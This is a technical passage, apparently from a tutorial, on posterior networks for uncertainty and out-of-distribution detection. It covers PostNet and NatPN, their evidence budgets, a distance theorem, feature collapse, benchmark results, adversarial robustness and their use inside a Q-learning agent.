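| 3 | 0.0044 | 1.06 | 0.0004 |

This single map doubles the density at the centre, and the density further out falls to compensate. A stack of such maps with different centres can approximate the distribution of real data.

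### One density per class

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) introduced PostNet in *Posterior Network*. It is a classifier, and it replaces the first step of the evidential calculation, in which the network output the evidence directly. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns x into a latent vector z.
2. A separate normalising flow for each class k gives the density p(z | k), which is high where training examples of that class are common.
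3. The evidence for class k is eₖ = Nₖ · p(z | k), where Nₖ is the number of training examples in the class.
4. The Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = eₖ + 1, and the class probabilities and vacuity follow as before.

Suppose the lander's training data contain 600 landings, 200 crashes and 200 drifts off the screen. At the latent point of a routine descent, the three densities are 0.03, 0.005 and 0.005. Multiplying each count by its density gives evidence of (18, 1, 1), as in the earlier example, and the vacuity is 0.13. At the latent point of an unfamiliar state, all three densities might be 0.00001. The evidence then totals 0.01, each probability is close to a third, and the vacuity is 0.997.

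The loss has two parts. The first is the expected cross-entropy, the average of −log pₖ for the true class k over class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. It equals ψ(S) − ψ(αₖ), where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If the flight ends in a landing, this term is 0.20 for the routine descent and would be 1.5 with no evidence. The second part subtracts the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, so a wider spread lowers the loss. Charpentier and colleagues give the entropy a weight of 10⁻⁵ and report that the results depend little on this choice.

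The encoder and the flows train together on this loss, without unfamiliar examples. Shen and colleagues prove that the loss is equivalent to the one in Belief Matching, the direct evidential method they also tested. With a flat prior, the entropy and the KL penalty differ only by a constant. PostNet's distinguishing feature is therefore its use of density.

### A fixed budget of certainty

The evidence for class k, integrated over the latent space, always equals Nₖ. These integrals sum to N over all classes, where N is the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Training can redistribute it across the latent space but can't increase it.

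Suppose a latent space has 100 cells, each with a volume of 1, and the network trains on 1,000 flights. Total evidence is then fixed at 1,000, and an even spread gives each cell 10. If the flights occupy 20 of the cells and training raises the evidence in each to 49, those cells use 980 of the total. The other 80 share the remaining 20, or 0.25 each. Their evidence falls from 10 to 0.25 even though the loss has no term for empty cells. A direct evidential network has no fixed total. In the earlier example, evidence follows max(0, 3x), which has an infinite total and so cannot be a multiple of a density.

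The budget fixes the total evidence but doesn't limit its peak. If the encoder packs the same 1,000 flights into two cells, the evidence there can approach 500, although the agent has gained no experience. Shen and colleagues derived an optimal evidence of 1/λ, which is 100,000 for PostNet, whose entropy weight λ is 10⁻⁵. The lander's 1,000 flights could reach that value if the encoder packed them into a volume of 0.01, which in PostNet's default six-dimensional latent space is a cube with sides of about 0.46. A posterior network's evidence therefore depends on how tightly the encoder groups its training data, so it isn't a literal count of similar observations either.

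The constraint also applies to the latent points, not the inputs. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same latent point as a familiar one, both receive the same evidence. This failure is known as feature collapse.

### One density for any kind of target

PostNet handles only classification, and it needs one flow for each class. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) removed both restrictions in *Natural Posterior Network* (NatPN). In NatPN, a linear decoder maps the latent vector z to a prediction of the target, χ. A single normalising flow uses the same z to determine the evidence n, which estimates how much the training data support that prediction.

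This split works for any target distribution in the exponential family, which includes the categorical distribution for classes, the normal distribution for real numbers and the Poisson distribution for counts. Each member has sufficient statistics, a few quantities whose averages contain all the information a sample provides about the distribution's parameters. For a normally distributed target y, they are y and y², so χ consists of the mean of y and the mean of y². For classes, χ is a vector of probabilities. The lander's evidence of (18, 1, 1), for example, corresponds to n = 20 and χ = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

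NatPN combines the prediction with a fixed prior through the same weighted average as in the coin example:

n_post = n_prior + n

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n).

The output returns to the prior as n approaches 0, so the designer should choose a prior that is a safe default. The loss is again the expected negative log-likelihood minus a weighted entropy.

NatPN also changes the budget. The evidence is n = N_H · p(z), where the budget N_H grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions, H, because densities shrink rapidly as dimensions are added. For a standard normal distribution in 16 dimensions, the average density at points drawn from it is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. A budget of 60,000, the number of training images in a typical digit dataset, would give those points average evidence of about 0.0001, so predictions would fall back to the prior even for familiar inputs.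 One of the budgets in the NatPN paper, (4π)^(H/2), brings the average evidence up to 1. According to the paper, budgets of this kind were more stable than a budget equal to the number of training examples. However, a budget that depends only on H doesn't change when the training set doubles, which further weakens the link between evidence and experience.

### A regression update in numbers

For regression, Charpentier and colleagues set χ_prior = (0, 100) and n_prior = 1, which gives the prior a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 − 0² = 100. They rescale the targets to unit variance, so the prior's standard deviation of 10 is very wide. Suppose the decoder outputs χ = (10, 101), which gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 101 − 10² = 1. A mean of 10 would be extreme for a rescaled target, but it makes the shift easy to see. Suppose also that the decoder gives this output for both a familiar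 input, where the flow assigns evidence of 99, and an unfamiliar one, where it assigns 0.01.

For the familiar input, n_post is 100, the posterior mean is (1 × 0 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 9.9, and the mean square is (1 × 100 + 99 × 101) / 100 = 100.99. For the unfamiliar input, n_post is 1.01, the posterior mean is 0.1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.099, and the mean square is 101.01 / 1.01 ≈ 100.01, so the network's prediction of 10 has almost no effect on the posterior.

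The next step converts these values into the four parameters of the NIG distribution. The mean m is the first entry of χ_post. Both pseudo-counts, ν and 2α, equal the evidence n_post. (The NatPN paper writes λ for ν.) Finally, β = n_post · (χ₂ − m²) / 2, where χ₂ is the posterior mean square.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence n | 99 | 0.01 |
| Posterior mean m | 9.9 | 0.099 |
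| ν | 100 | 1.01 |
| α | 50 | 0.505 |
| β | 149 | 50.5 |
| Aleatoric variance, β / (α − 1) | 3.04 | −102 (invalid) |
| Epistemic variance, β / (ν(α − 1)) | 0.03 | −101 (invalid) |
| Entropy of the NIG distribution | 0.24 | 12.25 |

Deep evidential regression forces α above 1, but NatPN's prior starts at α = 0.5, and α exceeds 1 only when n does. When α is below 1, the expected variance is infinite, but the formula returns a meaningless negative number. The variance formulas therefore fail on the inputs that a detector has to flag, and an alarm triggered by high variance would miss a value of −101.

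The entropy of the NIG distribution is finite for every positive α, which is a good reason to use it as the OOD score. In the example, it rises from 0.24 to 12.25, close to the prior's value of 12.29. However, it also rises with noise. If the familiar input had a predicted variance of 100 instead of 1, with the same evidence of 99, its entropy would be 5.52. To ignore noise, an engineer can use low evidence as the score instead, as Charpentier and colleagues do in their OOD tests. They use the entropy to measure the two kinds of uncertainty together.

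### Results on tables and images

Both papers tested prediction on fixed datasets, with no agent acting in an environment. They mainly report the area under the precision–recall curve, which here measures how consistently the inputs that a method ranks as most familiar are familiar. A perfect score is 100. Random guessing scores the percentage of familiar inputs in the test set, rather than the 50 it would score on AUROC, so scores are comparable only within a row of the table.

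Sensorless Drive, the dataset closest to a control system, contains measurements of the current in an electric motor, which the network sorts into 11 classes. Both papers removed two classes from training and used them as unfamiliar inputs. In the image classification test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers. For regression, one network predicted hourly bike rentals after training only on summer data, and another estimated depth in photographs of rooms and then received street scenes. The evidential methods use evidence as the score, while ensembles and dropout use the variance of their predictions.

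| Test | PostNet | NatPN | Ensemble | Dropout | Another single-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive, removed classes (2020) | 88.7 | – | 50.6 | 40.6 | 38.1 (Prior Network) |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (2020) | 77.7 | – | – | 53.6 | 49.4 (Prior Network) |
| Sensorless Drive, removed classes (2021) | 92.6 | 79.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 30.1 (Prior Network) |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (2021) | 79.2 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 81.8 (distilled ensemble) |
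| Bike rentals, winter (2021) | – | 55.0 | 42.5 | 15.3 | 17.2 (deep evidential regression) |
| Rooms, street scenes (2021) | – | 93.2 | – | 84.9 | 62.7 (deep evidential regression) |

The advantage is largest on the motor data, Sensorless Drive. An experiment that removed parts of PostNet suggests that the density is responsible. Removing the flows lowered the score on this dataset from 88.7 to 31.2, and accuracy also fell sharply. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the score only to 82.6. In a third version, the flows were trained after the encoder was finished, as an engineer might do with an agent that is already trained. This version scored 71.8 on the motor data. On Segment, a smaller dataset that describes patches of outdoor images, it scored 99.9, slightly above the complete network's 98.1.

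On images, the lead is smaller and depends on the comparison. In the 2021 test, an ensemble of only five networks beat both posterior networks on house numbers. An ensemble of NatPNs, which adds up its members' evidence, reached 83.2, but it takes about as long to run as any other ensemble. In the 2020 test with a simpler encoder, PostNet's evidence scored 72.8, and dropout scored 72.9 when it used the highest class probability instead of the variance.

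The Prior Networks were also at a disadvantage because, in most of these tests, their only OOD training data was random noise. For CIFAR-10 in 2021, Charpentier and colleagues instead trained the Prior Network on images of house numbers, which it then detected almost perfectly, scoring 99.9. On photographs of celebrities, which it had not seen in training, it scored 59.6, compared with 76.9 for NatPN. This supports the earlier concern about choosing OOD training data.

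In regression, NatPN clearly outperformed deep evidential regression. However, it scored only 23.3 on spring bike rentals and 27.8 on autumn rentals, compared with 21.3 and 22.0 for an ensemble. The depth test used a single training run, and NatPN's noise estimate separated rooms from streets better than its evidence did (98.9 against 93.2).

The most consistent results came from inputs far outside the normal range. In both papers, some networks trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 were tested on images with values from 0 to 255, much like readings from a faulty sensor that reports in the wrong units. Among networks trained on handwritten digits, PostNet scored 100 on unscaled images of clothing, while a Prior Network trained with noise scored 9.0. On the equivalent CIFAR-10 test, NatPN scored 94.9, the ensemble 89.2 and dropout 49.7. The NatPN paper also proves, under certain assumptions,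 that the evidence vanishes for inputs far enough from the training data.

The flow adds little to the running time. On a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, NatPN took 76 milliseconds and PostNet took 89, compared with 62 for a Prior Network. The ensemble took 362 milliseconds and dropout took 408. PostNet's extra time grows with the number of classes, whereas NatPN always evaluates one flow.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. In the image tests of Shen and colleagues, NatPN scored well below PostNet on several unfamiliar datasets. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) tuned PostNet and the 2018 evidential network and found that other methods beat both on every metric, including AUROC for OOD detection. Its unfamiliar inputs were corrupted versions of familiar images, a subtler change than a new dataset. PostNet remains a standard baseline, and *Credal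 and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) retrained it with ten random seeds, still using six radial flows per class. None of these studies repeated the motor-current test, where the original advantage was largest.

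## What the guarantee for distant inputs covers

Charpentier and colleagues prove that NatPN's evidence approaches zero as inputs move far from the training data, a guarantee that direct evidential networks lack. However, the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and most faults in a control system produce readings of ordinary size. Detecting those faults depends on how much information about the input the encoder preserves.

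### The theorem and its proof

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, according to which of its units are on. Within each region the encoder is an affine function,

f(x) = Vx + a,

with a different matrix V and vector a for each region. The theorem assumes that the rows of every V are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. It also assumes that the latent density p has bounded derivatives, which rules out arbitrarily sharp spikes. Then, for almost every input x,

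p(f(δx)) → 0 as δ → ∞.

The evidence is proportional to this density, so it also tends to zero. "Almost every" means that the exceptions fill no volume in the input space. The proof has three steps:

1. As δ grows, δx moves along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it. Beyond some value of δ, the ray stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the latent vector is δ·Vx + a. Unless Vx is zero, its length grows without limit.
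3. The density must vanish along this path. Suppose it kept returning to some positive value ε. Because the derivatives are bounded, each of those points would sit in a ball of fixed radius where the density exceeds ε/2. Infinitely many separate balls would contain infinite probability, but the total is 1.

In its third step, the published proof instead integrates the density along the path itself. The argument with balls is safer because, in several dimensions, a density can integrate to 1 over the whole space and still have an infinite integral along one line. Radial flows need neither argument. Each radial map moves a point by a bounded distance, so a latent vector that goes to infinity still does so after the flow, and the normal density there tends to zero.

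### Ordinary networks and deep kernel learning

In an ordinary ReLU classifier, by contrast, scaling up almost any input drives the probability of one class towards 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, on the sole condition that no two outputs have the same gradient within any linear region of the network. As the scaling factor δ grows, the input eventually stays in one linear region, where the gap between outputs with different slopes keeps widening. If two outputs equal 0.3δ and 0.1δ, the softmax probability of the larger is 0.88 at δ = 10 and 0.99995 at δ = 50. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the same applies to standard policy networks, so an extreme sensor reading can make an agent almost certain of its action.

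For another type of classifier, Hein and colleagues can say how far is far enough. A radial basis function network adds up bumps of the form exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to one training example. All K class probabilities lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With three classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, the required distance is 2.07. Making A a thousand times larger raises it only to 3.34. An engineer could compare such a figure with the range of the sensors. The NatPN theorem provides no distance.

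Deep kernel learning has a theorem much closer to NatPN's. An encoder turns inputs into latent vectors, and a Gaussian process predicts the target from each vector's similarity to a set of learned reference points. When a vector is similar to none of them, the variance of the prediction returns to a fixed prior value. Charpentier and colleagues prove that this happens as δ grows, using the same first two steps as in the proof for NatPN. The latent vector moves away from every reference point, and all the similarities fall to zero. Any weakness in the assumptions about the encoder therefore affects both guarantees.

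### When the latent space is larger than the state

The assumption of independent rows fails in two agents published by Charpentier and colleagues. Their CartPole agent has a state of four numbers and a posterior network with 16 latent dimensions, so V has 16 rows of four entries each, of which at most four can be linearly independent. Their LunarLander agent has the same problem, with eight inputs and 16 latent dimensions. Their deep kernel agents used 64 latent dimensions.

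The proof uses the assumption only to ensure that Vx is not zero, and for almost every x a single non-zero entry in V is enough. These agents also use radial flows, so the conclusion holds as long as the encoder is not constant in any region that extends to infinity. Such a region is possible in principle. For example, an encoder with the single unit max(0, 5 − x) outputs 0 for every x above 5, so the evidence is the same at 6 as at 6 million. This is less likely with many units. The networks in the NatPN paper also used leaky ReLUs, which have a non-zero slope even for negative inputs.

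The exceptions allowed by "almost every" are more of a concern. If only the lander's tilt sensor fails, one coordinate grows while the other seven stay normal. An encoder that doesn't use tilt will produce the same evidence however large the reading becomes. Charpentier and colleagues think this may be desirable, since an input that doesn't affect the prediction need not affect its uncertainty. That is reasonable for a prediction task, but an operator would still want to know that the sensor had failed.

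### Physical states are bounded

The theorem gives no rate at which the evidence falls as inputs become more distant, and no threshold follows from it. Suppose a one-dimensional encoder computes z = 0.01x and the latent density is standard normal. At x = 100, the evidence is still 61 per cent of its peak, so if familiar readings lie between −1 and 1, a reading 100 times too large could easily pass as familiar. At x = 1,000, the evidence is practically zero. The evidence also need not fall steadily, because the latent vector may cross a familiar area as the input moves farther away.

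A working control system rarely comes near this limit. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Much larger values require a broken sensor or an error in the units. The prediction test closest to this limit gave the bike-rental model unscaled inputs. NatPN scored 100 and deep evidential regression 35.0, but the ensemble also scored 100 and dropout 99.99, though no theorem covers either method. NatPN did far worse on the seasons left out of training, which had values of ordinary size.

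Many control faults resemble the missing seasons more than the unscaled inputs. A tilt sensor that drops to zero gives the same reading as an upright craft. Faults can also combine ordinary values into an impossible state. For example, the inputs might show a lander directly above the pad at height 1.2, upright and falling at 0.5, with both leg flags set to 1. The height and speed are normal early in a descent, and both flags equal 1 at the end of every good landing, but a craft in mid-air can't have its legs on the ground.

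This state isn't distant. Its vector has a length of about 1.9, compared with 1.4 for a lander standing on the pad. Multiplying it by a large enough δ would make the evidence vanish, but the agent receives the state unscaled, at δ = 1, where the theorem implies nothing about the evidence. The theorem also doesn't cover disturbed actions, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested has a guarantee for them.

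### Feature collapse in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier trains on two round clusters of points, one per class, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The first coordinate is enough to separate them, so the encoder might compute only z = x₁. The input (2, 50) is far from both clusters, but its latent value is 2, the centre of the second cluster, so it receives as much evidence as a typical training example.

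This encoder satisfies the theorem's condition because its V is the single row (1, 0). Scaling the input (2, 50) tenfold to (20, 500) moves the latent value to 20, where the evidence is practically zero. The guarantee therefore holds, but the detector still misses the unscaled input.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the same effect in a trained network. With two clusters as training data, an unconstrained encoder squeezed the whole plane onto a line. A marked point from an unrelated area ended up among the latent points of one class.

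Training does little to prevent this collapse. A classifier can often fit its data better by discarding information it doesn't need. In deep kernel learning, the loss encourages collapse directly because it includes the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k². It falls from 0.75 to 0.02 as k rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so moving latent points together reduces this term of the loss.

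In PostNet, the entropy term works in the other direction, because it favours low densities and so spreads out the latent points. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, interpret the term as a defence against collapse, although the PostNet paper doesn't present it that way. It is probably a weak defence, because the term has a tiny weight in the loss. NatPN detects only changes relevant to the task, as its paper acknowledges. For example, a network that classifies objects by shape would probably miss a change of colour.

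The impossible lander state could escape detection in the same way. Height and speed already indicate whether the craft has landed, so the leg flags add little to Q-value prediction. If the encoder drops the flags, a lander in mid-air with both set to 1 has the same latent vector as one in a routine descent.

### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies try to make latent distances follow input distances. They aim for constants c₁ and c₂, both positive, such that any two inputs satisfy

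c₁ · (input distance) ≤ latent distance ≤ c₂ · (input distance).

The lower bound prevents collapse. In the example, (2, 0) and (2, 50) are 50 apart as inputs but 0 apart in the latent space, which violates the lower bound for every positive c₁. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the latent space.

A gradient penalty is a loss term that pushes the size of the encoder's gradient towards a fixed value, usually 1. It works with any architecture, but training has to differentiate through the gradient, which roughly doubles the computation in the backward pass. The penalty is a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that its effect is sensitive to its weight in the loss.

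Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix to cap the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This provides only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, the sum shrinks them by no more than half. A cap of 1 or more does not guarantee a lower bound. When Postels and colleagues tuned one such method on handwritten digits, they tried caps from 1 to 15 and chose 6. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales latent values, can undo the cap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretch factors of up to about 12 in these layers and had to apply spectral normalisation to them too.

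A reconstruction term requires a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the input from the latent vector. If the encoder keeps only x₁, the decoder gets no information about x₂, so the loss rises. The term needs no measure of distance and works with any architecture. But the decoder trains only on familiar data. If x₂ was always close to 0 in training, the decoder can output 0 for x₂ every time, and dropping the coordinate will barely raise the loss.

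Postels and colleagues timed these methods on CIFAR-10 images with the same large network on one graphics card:

| Method | Training per image (ms) | Prediction per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Gradient penalty (DUQ) | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| Spectral normalisation (SNGP) | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Reconstruction term (MIR) | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |

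The extra computation is mainly in training, so a deployed agent could still run any of the single-pass methods quickly. Changing the architecture may be harder, because the Q-learning agents of Charpentier and colleagues use small fully connected encoders, which would need residual connections before spectral normalisation could prevent collapse.

The size of the latent space creates a further conflict. No continuous encoder can satisfy the lower bound for all inputs if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore removed a layer that had reduced the latent vector to 25 numbers, and kept 640. But Postels and colleagues found that PostNet needs about ten dimensions or fewer to train stably. This restriction hurt its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 52 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary classifier. The conflict is easier to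 avoid in small control tasks. The CartPole agent maps a state of four numbers to 16 latent dimensions, which breaks the theorem's row condition but leaves room to keep different states apart.

### Evidence from image tests

Constrained encoders can detect unfamiliar images well. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two forms of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. With the constraint, the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. However, the constrained versions also used a different and more accurate network, so the gains cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

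Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the remedies. They trained models on handwritten digits, rotated the test images by up to 180 degrees, and checked whether the models were more uncertain when they were wrong. A stronger reconstruction term helped, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between its strength and the quality of the uncertainty. The correlation was −0.83 for the gradient penalty, and 0.61 and −0.43 for two methods with spectral normalisation. The strength of the distance constraints also had no strong link to how well the models detected unfamiliar datasets. The researchers suspect that ordinary distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images are. This may matter less for a state of eight physical quantities, but they did not test such a case.

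The main test used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one. Dropout scored 0.866, the ensemble 0.850 and SNGP 0.833. PostNet scored 0.784, almost the same as the entropy of an ordinary classifier's probabilities, at 0.782. PostNet probably scored lower than the first three because a latent vector's position also reflects details unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. An agent's alarm could likewise go off in harmless new situations and fail to go off when the Q-values are wrong.

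The result was more extreme on images from a driving simulator. The networks learned to label each pixel in midday scenes and were then tested on scenes with a lower sun and heavier rain. DDU, which combines spectral normalisation with a density over latent vectors, scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, while the ensemble scored 0.863. Postels and colleagues left out PostNet because its training was too unstable for this task. The test measures errors in labels rather than decisions, since no agent was driving.

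### Deliberately perturbed inputs

The distance theorem offers no protection close to the original inputs, so an adversary can search there for inputs that the detector misjudges. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) used image and tabular data to test four networks that output Dirichlet distributions: PostNet, a Prior Network, the 2018 evidential network and a distilled ensemble. High certainty was a good sign that a prediction was correct on clean inputs but not on perturbed ones, and none of the four networks reliably detected inputs that had been altered to change their predicted class.

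OOD detection was just as fragile. The scores below are again areas under the precision–recall curve, and the perturbations target the uncertainty estimate itself.

| PostNet test | No perturbation | Small (0.1) | Medium (1.0) | Large (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, familiar images perturbed | 81.8 | 64.3 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| House numbers, unfamiliar images perturbed | 81.8 | 60.5 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
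| Motor data, familiar inputs perturbed | 74.5 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| Motor data, unfamiliar inputs perturbed | 74.5 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 99.4 |

Perturbing familiar inputs causes false alarms, and perturbing unfamiliar ones causes missed alarms. The last row is consistent with the theorem. Motor measurements have no fixed range, so a large perturbation can move an input far from the training data, where PostNet's evidence vanishes, but a small perturbation is enough to defeat PostNet. The other three networks never scored above 40 on that row once the inputs were perturbed.

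Kopetzki and colleagues also added perturbed or noisy examples to the training data. This tended to make the networks more robust on either familiar or unfamiliar images, but less robust on the other. Perturbations chosen to mislead the detector are worst cases, unlike random sensor noise. They are most relevant to an agent whose camera or data link an attacker can reach.

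## A posterior network inside a Q-learning agent

The image and tabular tests used fixed datasets. An agent's choices determine which data it collects, and its training targets change as it learns, so good results on images may not hold for agents. In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues ran the main direct test of posterior networks in reinforcement learning. They built one into a DQN and compared it with dropout, an ensemble and deep kernel learning on three small control tasks.

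The study starts from four desiderata, properties that an agent's uncertainty should have:

1. Longer training in an environment lowers the agent's epistemic uncertainty about states from that environment.
2. An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty learns from fewer steps than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
3. Epistemic uncertainty is higher in environments that differ greatly from the training environment.
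4. Sampling from epistemic uncertainty, both in training and afterwards, leads to higher reward in altered environments.

No agent can do well in every altered environment, so Charpentier and colleagues look at reward and uncertainty together. An agent's uncertainty should rise in environments where its reward falls.

### From a state to an action

The agent is a NatPN with a separate output for each action. For a state s, the calculation has four steps:

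1. The encoder turns s into a latent vector z of 16 numbers.
2. For each action a, a linear decoder turns z into χ(s, a), which represents the mean and the mean square of the Q-value.
3. For each action, a separate radial flow gives the density at z, and the evidence n(s, a) is proportional to that density.
4. The agent averages χ(s, a) with a prior that has a mean of 0, a mean square of 100 and a weight of 1. The result is an NIG distribution for each action.

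A LunarLander agent therefore has one encoder, four decoders and four flows, all of which run in a single pass. Training draws transitions from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's recent experience, and minimises the squared difference between the predicted Q-value and the TD target, as in an ordinary DQN. The OOD score is the entropy of the NIG distribution for a state and action, while the entropy of the normal distribution over returns measures noise.

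The agent can choose actions in three ways. Greedy selection works as in an ordinary DQN, with some random actions during training. Aleatoric sampling draws a possible return for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Epistemic sampling, a form of Thompson sampling, does the same but draws a possible mean return for each action.

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 50 and 48, each with an aleatoric variance of 25 and an epistemic variance of 0.25. If both distributions are roughly normal, an agent that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty picks the worse action about 39 per cent of the time, while one that samples from its epistemic uncertainty does so about 0.2 per cent of the time. More training shrinks only the epistemic variance, so the first agent keeps making this mistake however much it has trained on that state.

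### What the evidence counts

Charpentier and colleagues measure how the agent's uncertainty behaves, but they do not examine what its evidence is a count of. Readers have to infer that from the agent's equations.

Each transition contains one action, and its squared error depends only on that action's Q-value, so training on it updates only the shared encoder and that action's decoder and flow. The flow for the lander's left engine, for example, is trained only on states in which the agent fired that engine. This is useful in principle, because firing the left engine can be unfamiliar even in a familiar state.

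PostNet multiplies each class's density by a budget equal to the number of examples in the class, but the 2022 study specifies only that an action's evidence is proportional to its density. If every action has the same budget, a rare action could end up with higher evidence than a common one. For example, in a routine descent the agent might fire the main engine 950 times and the left engine five times. The left engine's flow would then spread as much evidence over its few training states as the main engine's flow spreads over its many.

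Squared error also provides little training signal for the evidence. With the NatPN loss, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2021, more evidence lowers the loss even when the prediction is exact. For an exact prediction with a variance of 1, the expected negative log-likelihood falls from 1.46 to 0.93 as the posterior evidence rises from 2 to 100, while the squared error stays at zero.

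In the agent, evidence affects the loss only by reducing the prior's influence on the predicted Q-value. The prior mean is 0, so the prediction is the decoder's mean multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the evidence. The decoder can therefore match a TD target of 80 by outputting 160 with evidence of 1 or 80.8 with evidence of 99. Training raises the evidence only where shrinking the prediction towards zero makes it less accurate, and each further increase has less effect. With a decoder output of 80, raising the evidence from 1 to 2 moves the prediction by 13.3, whereas raising it from 99 to 100 moves it by 0.008. If the decoder's output is too high, lowering the evidence also reduces the error. In a state whose true Q-value is zero, the evidence can stay low even after thousands of visits.

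If the loss compares only the predicted mean with the TD target, no term in it trains the decoder's second output, the mean square, to estimate noise. Both the aleatoric uncertainty and the NIG entropy depend on that estimate.

### A prior centred on zero

The prior's standard deviation of 10 was very wide for the rescaled targets of the 2021 regression tests, but Q-values can be much larger. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 a good state is worth about 87. If the agent doesn't rescale its targets, the prior strongly contradicts its experience, and the entropy no longer falls steadily as evidence grows. Suppose the decoder outputs a mean of 80 and a variance of 1:

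| Evidence n | Posterior mean | Posterior variance (χ₂ − m²) | NIG entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 40 | 1,650 | 14.6 |
| 9 | 72 | 587 | 10.6 |
| 99 | 79.2 | 65 | 4.9 |

With evidence of 1, the average mixes two very different predictions, and the variance between them raises the entropy above its value with no evidence. An entropy threshold of 13 would therefore flag the state with evidence of 1 but miss the completely unfamiliar one. Scoring by low evidence, as in the 2021 OOD tests, avoids this error.

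The sign of the rewards matters as well. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm until its tip reaches a given height, and every step before that costs 1 point. All real Q-values are therefore zero or negative, so a prior mean of zero is optimistic. In CartPole it is pessimistic:

| Task | Action | Decoder's mean | Evidence | Predicted Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | often tried | 80 | 99 | 79.2 |
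| CartPole | barely tried | 85 | 0.25 | 17 |
| Acrobot | often tried | −40 | 99 | −39.6 |
| Acrobot | barely tried | −60 | 0.25 | −12 |

The greedy CartPole agent stays with the familiar action, while the greedy Acrobot agent picks the unfamiliar one even though its decoder gives that action a lower value. Preferring unfamiliar actions encourages exploration during training, but after deployment it leads the agent to choose actions it has rarely tried. According to *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018), optimistic starting values can fade quickly in ordinary neural networks, because updates for one action also lower the estimates for actions the agent has never tried. A posterior network returns to its prior wherever the density is low, so its optimism may last longer.

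The prior's effect also spreads between states. Suppose a CartPole transition leads to a state whose best action has a decoder mean of 80 and evidence of 1. The predicted Q-value there is 40, so the TD target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6 rather than 80.2. The agent then learns a value for the earlier state that is distorted by the next state's lack of evidence, even though the earlier state's own evidence can be high.

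### Targets that move

In the coin example, every toss comes from the same coin, but a state's TD target changes as the agent improves. The target might be 5 early in training and 60 later, even though the environment hasn't changed, so it makes little sense to count both as observations of one fixed quantity.

The usual assumption that errors are normally distributed is also doubtful. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained Q-learning agents on 19 small tasks and found that their TD errors, the differences between Q-values and their targets, often followed neither a normal nor a logistic distribution. On one Atari-style game, the distribution changed between the start of training and ten million steps. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that a deterministic environment with a deterministic optimal policy has no random TD errors.

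*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) identifies a deeper problem. A TD target contains the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so a Bayesian model fitted to such targets describes uncertainty about the Bellman operator, the rule that turns the current Q-values into new one-step targets, rather than about the true Q-values. Even a correct count would measure only how well the agent knows the result of one step, given its current estimate of the next state's value.

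The replay buffer further limits what the count covers. It holds 1,000 transitions in CartPole, or five full-length episodes, and 10,000 in LunarLander. By the end of training, a successful CartPole agent may have replaced all its early experience of falling poles with five long episodes near the upright position. The network's weights keep some trace of the older data, but nothing in the loss preserves the evidence for it.

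### Local and propagated uncertainty

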